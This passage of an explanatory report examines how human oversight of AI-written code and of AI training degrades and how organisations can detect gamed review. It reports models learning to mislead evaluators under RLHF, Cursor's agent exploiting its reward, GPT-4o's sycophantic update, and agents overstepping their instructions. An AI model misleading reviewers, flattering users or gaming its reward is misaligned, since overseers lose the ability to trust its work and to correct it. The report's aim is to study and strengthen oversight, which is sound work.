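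The label "no detected AI" is also unreliable. Bodkin and colleagues looked for traces such as a tool's signature in the change history, but some tools leave none. They found AI involvement in 17 per cent of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, which they describe as a minimum. The comparison group therefore includes some AI-written pull requests, which may partly explain why the two groups look so similar.

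### Pull requests written by agents

Coding agents are AI systems that can change a program and submit the result as a pull request with little human help. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. Only 16 per cent had any recorded human participation.

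These figures are much lower than Bodkin and colleagues' coverage partly because of how Duma and colleagues counted. They treated any pull request without comments as unreviewed, since they could not tell a silent approval from no review. They also counted unmerged pull requests, which are not escapes even when unreviewed, because their changes never enter the program.

Reviewers may even be right to leave such changes alone. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience, who said they did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They were more willing to spend time on one that had a limited scope, a clear rationale, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility, and more likely to postpone or reject one without these. The survey relies on self-reports, but it gives a plausible reason for some of the missing reviews.

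The choice of repositories also affects the figures. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people had participated in 30.1 per cent of the agent-written ones and 30.8 per cent of the human-written ones. Agent-written pull requests were slightly more likely to have some review, at 71 per cent compared with 65 per cent, because AI reviews were included. The researchers did not control for the size or complexity of the changes, so even this comparison is rough.

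How people took part differed more. In the same repositories, 26 per cent of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix formatting, compared with 2 per cent on human-written ones. A reviewer might give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after seeing an automated test fail. Most other human comments fell into a broad category that included both detailed criticism and comments like "thanks" and "lgtm". A count of human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluated the code, particularly when an agent wrote it.

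*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of agent-written pull requests, AIDev, but separated them by who submitted them. When a person submitted AI-assisted work, 79 per cent of merged pull requests had no comment or review from another person, compared with 19.8 per cent for work without detected AI help. When the AI tool submitted the work under its own account, the figure was under 2 per cent.

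Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI mainly for easy tasks, which would need less discussion. Newcomers' AI-assisted pull requests were merged in less than five hours on average, compared with more than three and a half days for newcomers' other pull requests. The faster merging could reflect easy tasks or careless approval, but the study did not examine what the changes contained.

Unrecorded inspection may explain part of the gap in review coverage between AI-written code submitted under a developer's account and code submitted under an agent's own account. A developer who runs an agent on their own computer may read the result closely before submitting it, but the platform lists them as the author and records no review. If the agent submits the same change under its own account and the developer comments on it, the platform records feedback from someone other than the author.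 The developer may have checked the code equally well in both cases.

The two studies also report different overall levels of human involvement, even though they use the same dataset. Gao and colleagues' counts imply that about 56 per cent of closed AI-assisted pull requests had no comment or review from another person, while Duma and colleagues found no recorded human participation in 84 per cent. The studies excluded different pull requests and counted different traces of review, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how much AI-written code people did not read.

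A team could record more of the checking its developers already do by asking them to review their agents' work on the platform. The record would be more complete, but coverage would rise even if nobody read more code than before. The coverage figure would also count a check by the person who commissioned the change as an independent review.

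## When an AI system is trained or chosen on approvals

In the cases so far, people gamed the metric, but when an AI system produces the work, the system can also change in response to approvals. Its developer may train it to produce what people accept, release the version users like best, or let it act alone where people nearly always approve. This can weaken oversight even if nobody intends it to, because reviewers approve some bad work by mistake, and a developer who rewards every approval also rewards whatever made those mistakes easy to make. The approval rate, the share of reviewed items that people approve, can then rise because the work improved, reviewers stopped checking, or the system got better at producing work that looks right.

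### Approvals as a training signal

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published an unusually clear account of training on approvals. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

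0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The formula doesn't measure whether the code is correct, so correctness counts only as far as it affects what people accept.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If that is a relative increase and both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Fewer unwanted suggestions help programmers concentrate, but a manager who saw only the acceptance rate might conclude that the model had become much better at writing code.

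Cursor now trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, after testing it for regressions. They also describe two occasions when the model learned to avoid low rewards without doing better work. Cursor found both problems and corrected the reward.

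Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. But the reward may not capture this, because users can't penalise a defect they haven't noticed, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. One of Cursor's measures, whether an edit stays in the program, is better than a click of approval because it gives defects some time to surface.

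### The proposed feedback loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how inattentive reviewers and training on approvals could make each other worse:

1. An AI agent asks its user to approve many steps and produces more material than the user can read.
2. The user tires, loses practice at the underlying work and starts approving plans because they read fluently.
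3. The developer treats those approvals as evidence of success.
4. Training then favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.
5. These give the user less reason to stop and think, so the next approvals are less informative still.

The paper is a position paper that describes the loop as "potential" and does not test it. It relies on other research to support the separate steps. For example, it cites Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that people preferred and trusted *sycophantic* models, which flatter or agree with the user too readily. Training on such preferences could plausibly make models more sycophantic. But the loop also requires people to miss bad plans, which is different from liking agreeable answers.

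### Evaluators who caught fewer errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, measured how this kind of training can affect reviewers. It examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually train one model to predict human judgements and then train another to score well on those predictions. The study used two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People judged 250 outputs from each model before the training and 250 after it, without knowing which was which.

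The 35 people who evaluated answers had three minutes for each. The ten students who evaluated programs had ten minutes for each and could run them. Wen and colleagues had an answer key, so they could calculate the detection rate. The table shows this rate for the items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| What the training rewarded | Change in approval rate | Evaluators' overall error rate | Detection rate |
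| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that earlier evaluators would accept | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 59.0% to 34.9% |
| Answers that users of a public comparison site would prefer | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 53.3% to 29.8% |
| Programs that pass two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 70.4% to 52.1% |

The models' correctness barely improved, so the extra approvals were mostly mistakes. After the training, the evaluators caught fewer than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than random guessing would have done, since each question had two possible answers.

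The reviewers put as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the original's. Those judging answers used the full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Someone monitoring reviewing time would therefore have seen nothing wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead, its errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

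These percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems, because the models had 7 billion parameters, the evaluators worked under tight limits without help from other software, and the reward for programs was based on an imitation of the students' habits rather than on their approvals. Much more capable models make fewer errors on such tasks, though the remaining errors may be harder to see. Cursor found that Composer, a model in commercial use, also exploited flaws in a reward based on users' responses, but did not measure whether users became worse at spotting defects.

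### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In 2025, OpenAI both trained and chose a model on approvals. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

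OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and those changes may also have contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more generally to too much attention to short-term feedback.

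Choosing the model on approvals was a separate mistake, and the evidence for it is clearer. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The company followed the users' approval over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". A sycophantic model could have been released this way even if nobody had trained it on ratings, because each time a company picks the best-liked of several versions, it optimises somewhat for the rating.

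OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems its testers notice, even when user trials look good. This lets a few testers' careful judgements override many quick ones from users. The policy would not help with the kind of error that Wen and colleagues studied if the testers were as likely to miss it as everyone else.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

Coding agents ask for permission before they run certain commands, and the approval rates for these requests are among the highest on record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of them. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rise could mean that the agent made better requests, that people read them less, or that more cautious users had moved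 to another mode.

Let q be the share of requests that a user ought to reject, d the detection rate and f the share of acceptable requests that the user rejects anyway. Then:

approval rate = 1 − q × d − (1 − q) × f

The approval rate doesn't show whether users catch every bad request or none of them. If 3 per cent of requests are bad and users reject only those, the approval rate is 97 per cent. It is also 97 per cent if one request in a thousand is bad and users catch none of the bad ones, but reject 3 per cent of the harmless ones because they would prefer a different command.

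The approval rate sets an upper limit on the share of bad requests that users caught. If users reject 3 per cent of requests and a separate audit finds that 10 per cent were bad, users caught at most 30 per cent of the bad ones. A high approval rate is a warning only when someone has an independent estimate of how many requests should have been rejected.

Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, so they were willing to say no, at least when a decision seemed worth their time. This does not show that they caught dangerous plans, because people also reject a plan when they change their minds about what they want.

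To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Unless the dangerous command was timed at random, those who had already answered 50 requests may have been hasty from the start.

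Anthropic used the study to support a change to its own product, an "auto mode" in which an AI classifier replaces most of the user's approvals. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, a large advantage over the testers even allowing for Anthropic's interest in the result. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic warned that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

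Approvals can also widen an agent's permissions without any decision by its developer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an Anthropic study of Claude Code use, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the share at over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the difference as growing trust, though users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

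An organisation that sees 97 per cent approval may conclude that the agent is reliable or that the reviewers are not paying attention, and either conclusion is a reason to ask people less often. Anthropic concluded that reviewers were not paying attention and tested this, which is much better than assuming that the agent was reliable. None of these figures shows that anyone trained Claude on the approvals, so they are evidence about reviewers and permissions, not about what happens when a system is trained on approvals.

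### When output grows faster than checking

Organisations may also stop checking because it costs too much. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls far less, because verification needs human time and experience, and because some results take a long time to show whether they were right. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify therefore widens. Catalini and colleagues sort work into four zones:

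| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm can profit from using unverified output because it keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. Some of that output will be what the paper calls "counterfeit utility", which scores well on the firm's metrics but doesn't do what people wanted. Verification also becomes scarcer over time, because junior staff no longer do the routine work that would have made them experts.

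Much depends on the assumption about verification. Suppose that reviewers can check everything this year and that output doubles annually. After three years, they could check 12.5 per cent of the output if their capacity stayed the same, 42 per cent if better tools raised it by half each year, and all of it if their capacity also doubled each year. Catalini and colleagues' theory is therefore persuasive where a person has to read and judge each result, but weaker where a machine can test results cheaply and reliably.

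They also warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. The study of Anthropic's classifier did not test for shared blind spots, so it does not settle whether the classifier is a counterexample. The dangerous commands in the study came from the researchers, so a classifier could catch nearly all of them and still miss the mistakes the agent itself tends to make. The 52 real cases are a better test of whether it catches those mistakes, but the sample is small.

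### Does this lead to a gradual loss of control?

Wen and colleagues warn that people could lose control of future AI systems without knowing it. In the version that follows from the feedback loop, people would keep the right to refuse, but their approvals would have less and less to do with whether the work was sound. Evidence exists for some of the links in that argument:

| Link | Status |
| --- | --- |
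| Developers train or choose AI systems on users' approval | Observed at Cursor and OpenAI |
| Such training can make errors harder for reviewers to catch | Observed by Wen and colleagues in small models |
| Reviewers catch less after many approvals | Observed by Anthropic within single sessions |
| Organisations use output that they cannot afford to verify | Predicted by Catalini and colleagues; falling human review of code is consistent with it |
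| Tired reviewers' approvals produce systems that weaken review further | Conjectured |
| The decline continues because nobody corrects it | Conjectured |

The loop depends on the last two. Developers combine approvals with other rewards, including some for correctness and safety, and those other rewards may be strong enough to stop each round from making the next one worse. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI models instead of human ratings. Training would then depend less on tired reviewers, but a model that learned to judge from human ratings could inherit the same weaknesses.

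The record of correcting such problems is encouraging so far. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Cursor noticed that its agent was exploiting the reward. But both problems were fairly conspicuous, since users could see the flattery and Cursor could see unusual patterns in its data. A defect that reviewers fail to notice produces no complaints, so these cases are little evidence of whether a company would catch a slow decline in how well reviewers detect defects.

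To measure such a decline, researchers would have to give comparable reviewers work from successive versions of a system, on tasks with known answers. The loop would be a much more serious concern if approvals kept rising while correctness stayed level and reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors. Wen and colleagues made this comparison across one round of training. Testing the claim of a gradual loss would require the same comparison across several rounds, with each version trained on reviewers' approvals of the previous one.

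## Testing oversight records for signs of gaming

An organisation that doubts its oversight metric can start with records it already has. Review software usually logs who approved an item and when, and often when they opened it. People who approve without checking tend to leave patterns in these logs that careful reviewers rarely produce. None of these patterns proves that an item went unchecked, but some take almost no effort to look for.

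### Six checks, starting with the cheapest

The easiest test compares approvals with the hours available. If a proper review takes five minutes, a reviewer has time for at most 72 items in six hours, so if they approve 400 in that time, at least 328 were not properly reviewed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as several people sharing a login or the reviewer having read the items the day before. A manager who knows about the test can defeat it by spreading the approvals over more accounts.

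Another check, which takes slightly more work, compares review time with the size of the item. A reviewer who spends four minutes each on a 50-line and a 1,000-line change to a program has probably not read the longer one, unless a tool generated most of it. The time between opening and approving an item is an upper limit on the time spent reading it, so a very short review is more informative than a long one.

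The next check is for bunching, an unusual number of results just inside a limit. If reviews must last at least five minutes, a cluster at five minutes and a few seconds suggests that reviewers are waiting for the minimum time to pass. A cluster just before a deadline is harder to interpret. People may have altered the times or rushed the work, but many also do honest work at the last minute.

Searching for identical comments is easy, but somebody then has to read the matches, because reviewers may have good reasons to reuse standard wording for a common fault. Repetition is more suspicious when the same comment appears on very different items, or mentions something the item does not contain.

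A more specific check is to look for approvals recorded before the reviewer opened the evidence. If someone approved a change at 10:02 and first opened its test report at 10:40, the approval cannot have rested on that copy of the report, however fast the reviewer reads. But the reviewer may have seen a printed copy, or the two systems' clocks may disagree. Once reviewers know about the check, they can pass it by opening every attachment and then approving without reading.

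The check that takes the most work compares the review records with an independent trace, meaning evidence that the reviewer neither produces nor controls, such as a building's entry log for an on-site inspection or a machine's own record of a test. Someone has to obtain this second set of data, match it to the review records and investigate the differences. This may be the only one of the six checks that works when a few people skip one test, as happened at Boeing's 787 factory.

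### Ambulances that arrived in eight minutes

The eight-minute target for English ambulances led to a well-documented test for bunching, which Bevan and Hamblin (2009) describe in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. The Commission for Health Improvement, the health service's inspectorate at the time, found altered times at one service and then reanalysed the data from every English ambulance service.

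Where the number of calls dropped abruptly at eight minutes instead of falling gradually, the inspectors tested the break in three steps:

1. They fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00 minutes.
2. They extended the line to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00.
3. They compared the prediction with the number the service had recorded.

If the line predicts 600 calls, for example, with a margin of error of 60 either way, and the service recorded 400, chance is a poor explanation. In most cases where the inspectors judged the break significant, the recorded number fell outside the 95 per cent margin of error. The method is better at detecting alterations than at counting them, because altered calls end up in the minute used to fit the line, which can make the prediction for the next minute too high.

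One service's records had a spike at eight minutes, but also at all the other whole minutes. Its staff had entered many of the times by hand and rounded them, so the cause was poor record-keeping, not gaming. Anyone who looked only at the eight-minute mark might have accused them of cheating. Checking for the same pattern at points where nobody gains from it can therefore help distinguish gaming from poor record-keeping.

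The test also helped show how much the gaming affected reported performance. The inspectors estimated that even the most extreme alterations improved a service's reported performance by at most 6 per cent, while performance had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999.

But the test could not detect every way of meeting the target. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening varied fivefold between services, which suggests that they defined such emergencies very differently. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* points out that the first vehicle to arrive met the target even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. Such a response could be of limited use even if it was recorded accurately.

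In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one ambulance service came forward, an audit found that six of 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. Some had started the clock late, which shortens every recorded time and so may not leave a spike at eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin favour also measuring how often patients' hearts start beating again after a cardiac arrest. If response times improved but that rate did not, someone should ask how the services shortened their times.

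Another option is to report measures that have no single cut-off. NHS England's *Ambulance Response* (2018), a review of newer standards, describes adding an average response time for one category of calls and a count of long waits. Changing a recorded time from 8:05 to 7:59 turns a failure into a success under the old target but barely affects an average. Staff could still lower an average by altering many records, and a bunching test would be less likely to detect this.

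### Altered answers in Chicago classrooms

A single suspicious pattern often has an innocent explanation, but two unrelated ones together are less likely to. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) used this idea to look for teachers and administrators in Chicago who had cheated on their pupils' tests, for example by altering answer sheets. The data included every pupil's answer to every question on the multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000.

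Their first indicator was an unusual rise and fall in scores. Altered answers raise a class's scores this year, but the pupils have learned nothing extra, so the gain should disappear next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against those of other classes, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated:

score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

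A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A good teacher's class that also ranks at 0.95 this year but at 0.50 next year scores 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

The second indicator combined four patterns in the answers:

- an improbable block of identical answers to consecutive questions
- answers that were unusually similar across the whole class
- similarity that was much stronger on some questions than on others
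- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Unusual rises and falls in scores were only weakly related to suspicious answers in most classrooms, but they became sharply more common among classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how common these rises and falls would have been without cheating and attributed the excess, 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year, to cheating. This method can estimate how much cheating there is without identifying which teachers cheated.

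To measure how much cheating their test missed, the researchers altered some answers themselves and ran it again. It detected the changes 4 per cent of the time when they altered three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, and just under 60 per cent of the time when they altered six answers for half the class. They also simulated a good teacher whose pupils made similar gains by learning, and the test wrongly flagged this teacher 2 per cent of the time.

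The strongest evidence came from a retest of 117 Chicago classrooms, which the school authorities ran a few weeks after the spring 2002 tests under conditions that prevented staff from cheating (Jacob and Levitt, 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). The next year's scores did not exist yet, so the researchers relied on that year's gains and answers. The table shows how average scores changed between the original test and the retest. For comparison, a typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

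| Classrooms | Number | Change in reading | Change in maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 21 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip-offs | 4 | −6.8 | – |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 17 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | −2.3 (subjects combined) | −2.3 (subjects combined) |

The comparison groups rule out some other explanations. Pupils knew that the retest would not count and may have tried less hard, but the randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points. Unusually high scores also tend to fall back by chance, but the classes with large gains and no suspicious answers kept nearly all of those gains. The researchers had picked the suspected classes for their extreme results, so the retest is weaker evidence of how well the method works in milder cases.

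In the retest, getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor of a fall in scores. Being in the most extreme 1 per cent on this measure was associated with a drop of about 10 points, compared with about 3 for identical blocks of answers. Identical blocks were not a particularly good predictor, although they look damning. Identical review comments may be similarly overrated, so an organisation should compare them with the results of back-checks before giving them much weight.

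### Why approval rates mislead

As with Claude Code's permission requests, a high approval rate does not show whether a reviewer is careless. If 1 per cent of items are defective, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent.

Even a long run of approvals is weak evidence of gaming. If each item has a 1 per cent chance of being defective, a perfect reviewer has a 0.99ⁿ chance of approving all *n* items. This chance stays above 5 per cent, a common threshold for calling a result surprising, until *n* reaches 299.

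| Share of items defective | Perfect reviewer's approval rate | Items without a rejection before the run is surprising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 |

Real reviewers miss some defects, so they can have longer runs without a rejection. If 1 per cent of items are defective, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of defects and never rejects a sound item has about a 5 per cent chance of approving 498 items in a row. A perfect reviewer has about the same chance of approving 299 in a row, so if a manager examines the records of 100 perfect reviewers with 299 items each, about five will have rejected nothing by chance. The manager may also have overestimated the defect rate.

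Comparing reviewers works better if the software assigns items at random, because each reviewer should then receive about the same share of defects. If colleagues reject 3 per cent of items and one reviewer rejects none out of 500, chance does not plausibly explain the difference, since about 15 rejections would be expected. The colleagues may still be too strict, and planted errors can help show whether they are or whether the reviewer is missing defects.

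### Behavioural signatures and how to fake them

Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring how people behave as they review the work of AI agents. They describe signatures based on time, overrides (how often the reviewer disagrees with the agent) and evidence-seeking. All of these have innocent explanations, and reviewers could fake them once they knew what was being measured.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How a reviewer could fake it |
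| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer has become more skilled | Leave the item open while doing something else |
| Reviews take no longer when the agent's work is more complex | The added steps are routine | Leave complex items open for longer |
| The reviewer disagrees less over time, or as the work becomes more complex | The agent has improved | Reject a few harmless items |
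| The reviewer does not ask for more information when the stakes rise | The file already contains it | Post filler comments or ask questions without using the answers |

Mitchell and colleagues do not test whether these signatures predict missed defects. A normal result doesn't rule out missed defects either. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators caught fewer errors after the AI model was trained, even though they spent as much time as before.

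Some ways of faking the signs of careful review do more harm than others. Leaving an item open to inflate the review time mostly spoils the data, but rejecting sound work for show makes someone redo it, and filler comments can hide useful ones. A target for rejections could therefore make an organisation's reviews worse.

An organisation can make faking harder by checking whether rejected items came back unchanged and then passed, or whether comments led to any revision. Reviewers can adapt to these checks too, but doing so takes more effort. A test is most useful when faking a good result takes about as much work as doing the review. Asking reviewers for a reason for their decision that refers to a specific part of the item comes closer to that standard than timing the review, although an AI tool could write a plausible reason in seconds.

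Running new tests on old records first is also sensible, because nobody could have adapted to a test that did not exist. Both the ambulance inspectors and Jacob and Levitt did this. Results from later records are harder to trust, because an improvement may mean only that people have learned what the test measures.

### Surveillance and the limits of suspicion

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that the measures are also open to Goodhart effects. They leave open how best to handle these problems. The surveillance objection is serious because a log of every pause can reveal a disability or an illness, and can make a careful reviewer with unusual habits look negligent.

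One response is to use the data only to start an inquiry, never to judge a reviewer. Bevan and Hamblin repeat an earlier claim that performance indicators are often "tin openers" rather than "dials", because they prompt investigation but do not give answers.

Arithmetic supports this approach. Suppose that 10 of 200 reviewers approve items without checking, and a test catches 60 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It will flag six careless reviewers and about four careful ones. If only two of the 200 are careless, about three quarters of the reviewers it flags will be careful.

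The Chicago school authorities used the statistical results to choose classrooms for retesting, not as proof of cheating. They then investigated the 29 classrooms with particularly large score declines on the retest, analysing erasures and visiting the schools. They also retested classrooms that nobody suspected, so being selected was not in itself an accusation.

An organisation could follow the same order by first back-checking some of the items that the flagged reviewer approved. If the items are sound, it can close the inquiry and delete the flag. If they are not, it should find out how much time the reviewer had before it assumes negligence, since the fault may lie with whoever set the workload.

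Staff may reasonably doubt that a manager who has seen a flag will disregard it in an appraisal. Keeping the detailed data away from line managers would make the promise not to use flags in appraisals more credible. Some pressure to game would remain, because nobody wants to be investigated. Bevan and Hamblin argue that measures which give people no incentive to game are unlikely to be taken seriously, so designers should plan for gaming from the start.

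The surveillance objection applies much less to the simplest check, which compares approvals with available hours. This check requires only two totals for each team and no minute-by-minute record of what anyone did.

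## Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors can help an organisation measure what share of defects its reviewers catch, because it knows how many errors it added. If it plants 40 and the reviewers find 30, their detection rate for those defects is 75 per cent. Logs can show that a reviewer had no time to read an item, but they can't be used to calculate this rate.

A reviewer who approves every item unread has full coverage but catches none of the planted errors, and leaving each file open for longer does not raise the number caught. Reviewers can still cheat on this measure by learning to recognise the planted errors or by rejecting nearly everything, so a test has to guard against both.

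### Setting up a test

At the bank whose staff review software-drafted replies to complaints, the designer could start by planting the kinds of mistakes that customers or auditors found after a reply went out, such as a wrong refund amount or a misread complaint. Some defects need a definition before anyone can plant them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that checking outputs for unfairness as well as inaccuracy requires choosing a standard of fairness. If the bank has no such standard, its reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a reply planted as unfair is a defect.

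Planted errors should be about as hard to find as real ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it had passed its automated tests. A planted error that fails those tests would be a poor measure of how well such developers read code, because the tests would catch it for them. The designer can check for giveaways by showing colleagues pairs of errors, one real and one planted, and asking which is which. If they are right much more than half the time, reviewers may also be able to tell the difference.

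Items with planted errors should arrive through the ordinary queue at unpredictable times, with the same kinds of file names and dates as other items. Only a few people should know which items have planted errors, and none of those people should benefit from a high score.

The worst outcome is a planted error that does real damage. If a reviewer approves a reply with a planted refund error, the bank's system must stop it and send the customer the correct version. In software, the system should block any pull request that contains a plant from merging, even after a reviewer approves it. Somebody also has to keep a register of the plants and confirm that each one has been removed.

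The bank should count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer stopped the reply, since noticing an error but letting it through protects nobody. It should also record how many sound replies the reviewer rejected. Feedback is most useful soon after the decision, while the reviewer still remembers the file. But the planted error can't be reused after feedback, because the reviewer knows about it and may tell colleagues.

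### What 30 out of 40 can show

A reviewer who catches 30 of 40 planted errors has a detection rate of 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 60 to 86 per cent. That is precise enough to tell a working review from a broken one, but not to rank reviewers. If a second reviewer catches 24 of the 40, the difference could easily be luck. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many planted errors.

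The interval allows for chance but not for recognition. Suppose that reviewers recognise 20 of the 40 as plants and catch all of those. They then caught only 10 of the other 20, so their detection rate for defects they did not recognise as plants is 50 per cent. In general, if *m* is the measured rate and *r* is the share of plants that reviewers recognise and always catch, the rate for the rest is:

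d = (m − r) / (1 − r)

If reviewers catch 75 per cent of planted errors, their catch rate for real errors is 67 per cent when they recognise a quarter of the plants as planted, and zero when they recognise three quarters. Using more plants of the same kind would narrow the interval around 75 per cent but would not correct this bias.

### Telling good reviewers from suspicious ones

A reviewer who rejects every item catches every planted error and scores 100 per cent without reading anything. To detect this, the organisation needs to measure both the share of planted errors the reviewer catches (the hit rate) and the share of sound items the reviewer rejects (the false-alarm rate).

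Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, combines the two rates. Langer and colleagues propose applying it to human oversight of AI. It separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell errors from sound work, from *response bias*, how readily they report an error given the evidence they see. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper about when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas:

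d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone who rejects at random. The criterion, c, measures response bias: it is positive for a reviewer who needs strong evidence to reject an item and negative for one who rejects readily. Four imaginary reviewers show why both are useful:

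| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| B | 90% | 15% | 2.32 | −0.12 |
| C | 75% | 40% | 0.93 | −0.21 |
| D | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |

B and D tie for first on hits alone, although D rejects nine items in ten at random. A and B are equally good at telling sound work from defective work, but B needs less evidence to reject an item.

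Among 1,000 replies with 10 defects, B would catch 9 on average and A 7.5, but B would also reject about 99 more sound replies. The bank should therefore prefer B if one missed defect costs it more than about 66 needless rejections.

A rejected item that contains no plant may still have a real defect, so somebody has to examine it before counting the rejection as a false alarm. The formulas also fail at rates of 0 and 100 per cent, where z is infinite, so small samples with perfect scores need an adjustment.

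### Fictional threats in airport luggage

Airport security has long used planted errors. Screeners check X-ray images of luggage for guns, knives and bombs, which hardly ever appear. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a pre-recorded image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the system records whether the screener flags it. The weapon exists only on the screen, so nobody has to retrieve it afterwards.

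*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that threat image projection (TIP) shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance. Many countries require it. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The hit rate doesn't include false alarms, so a screener could raise it by flagging more bags, though colleagues who had to search the extra bags would probably notice.

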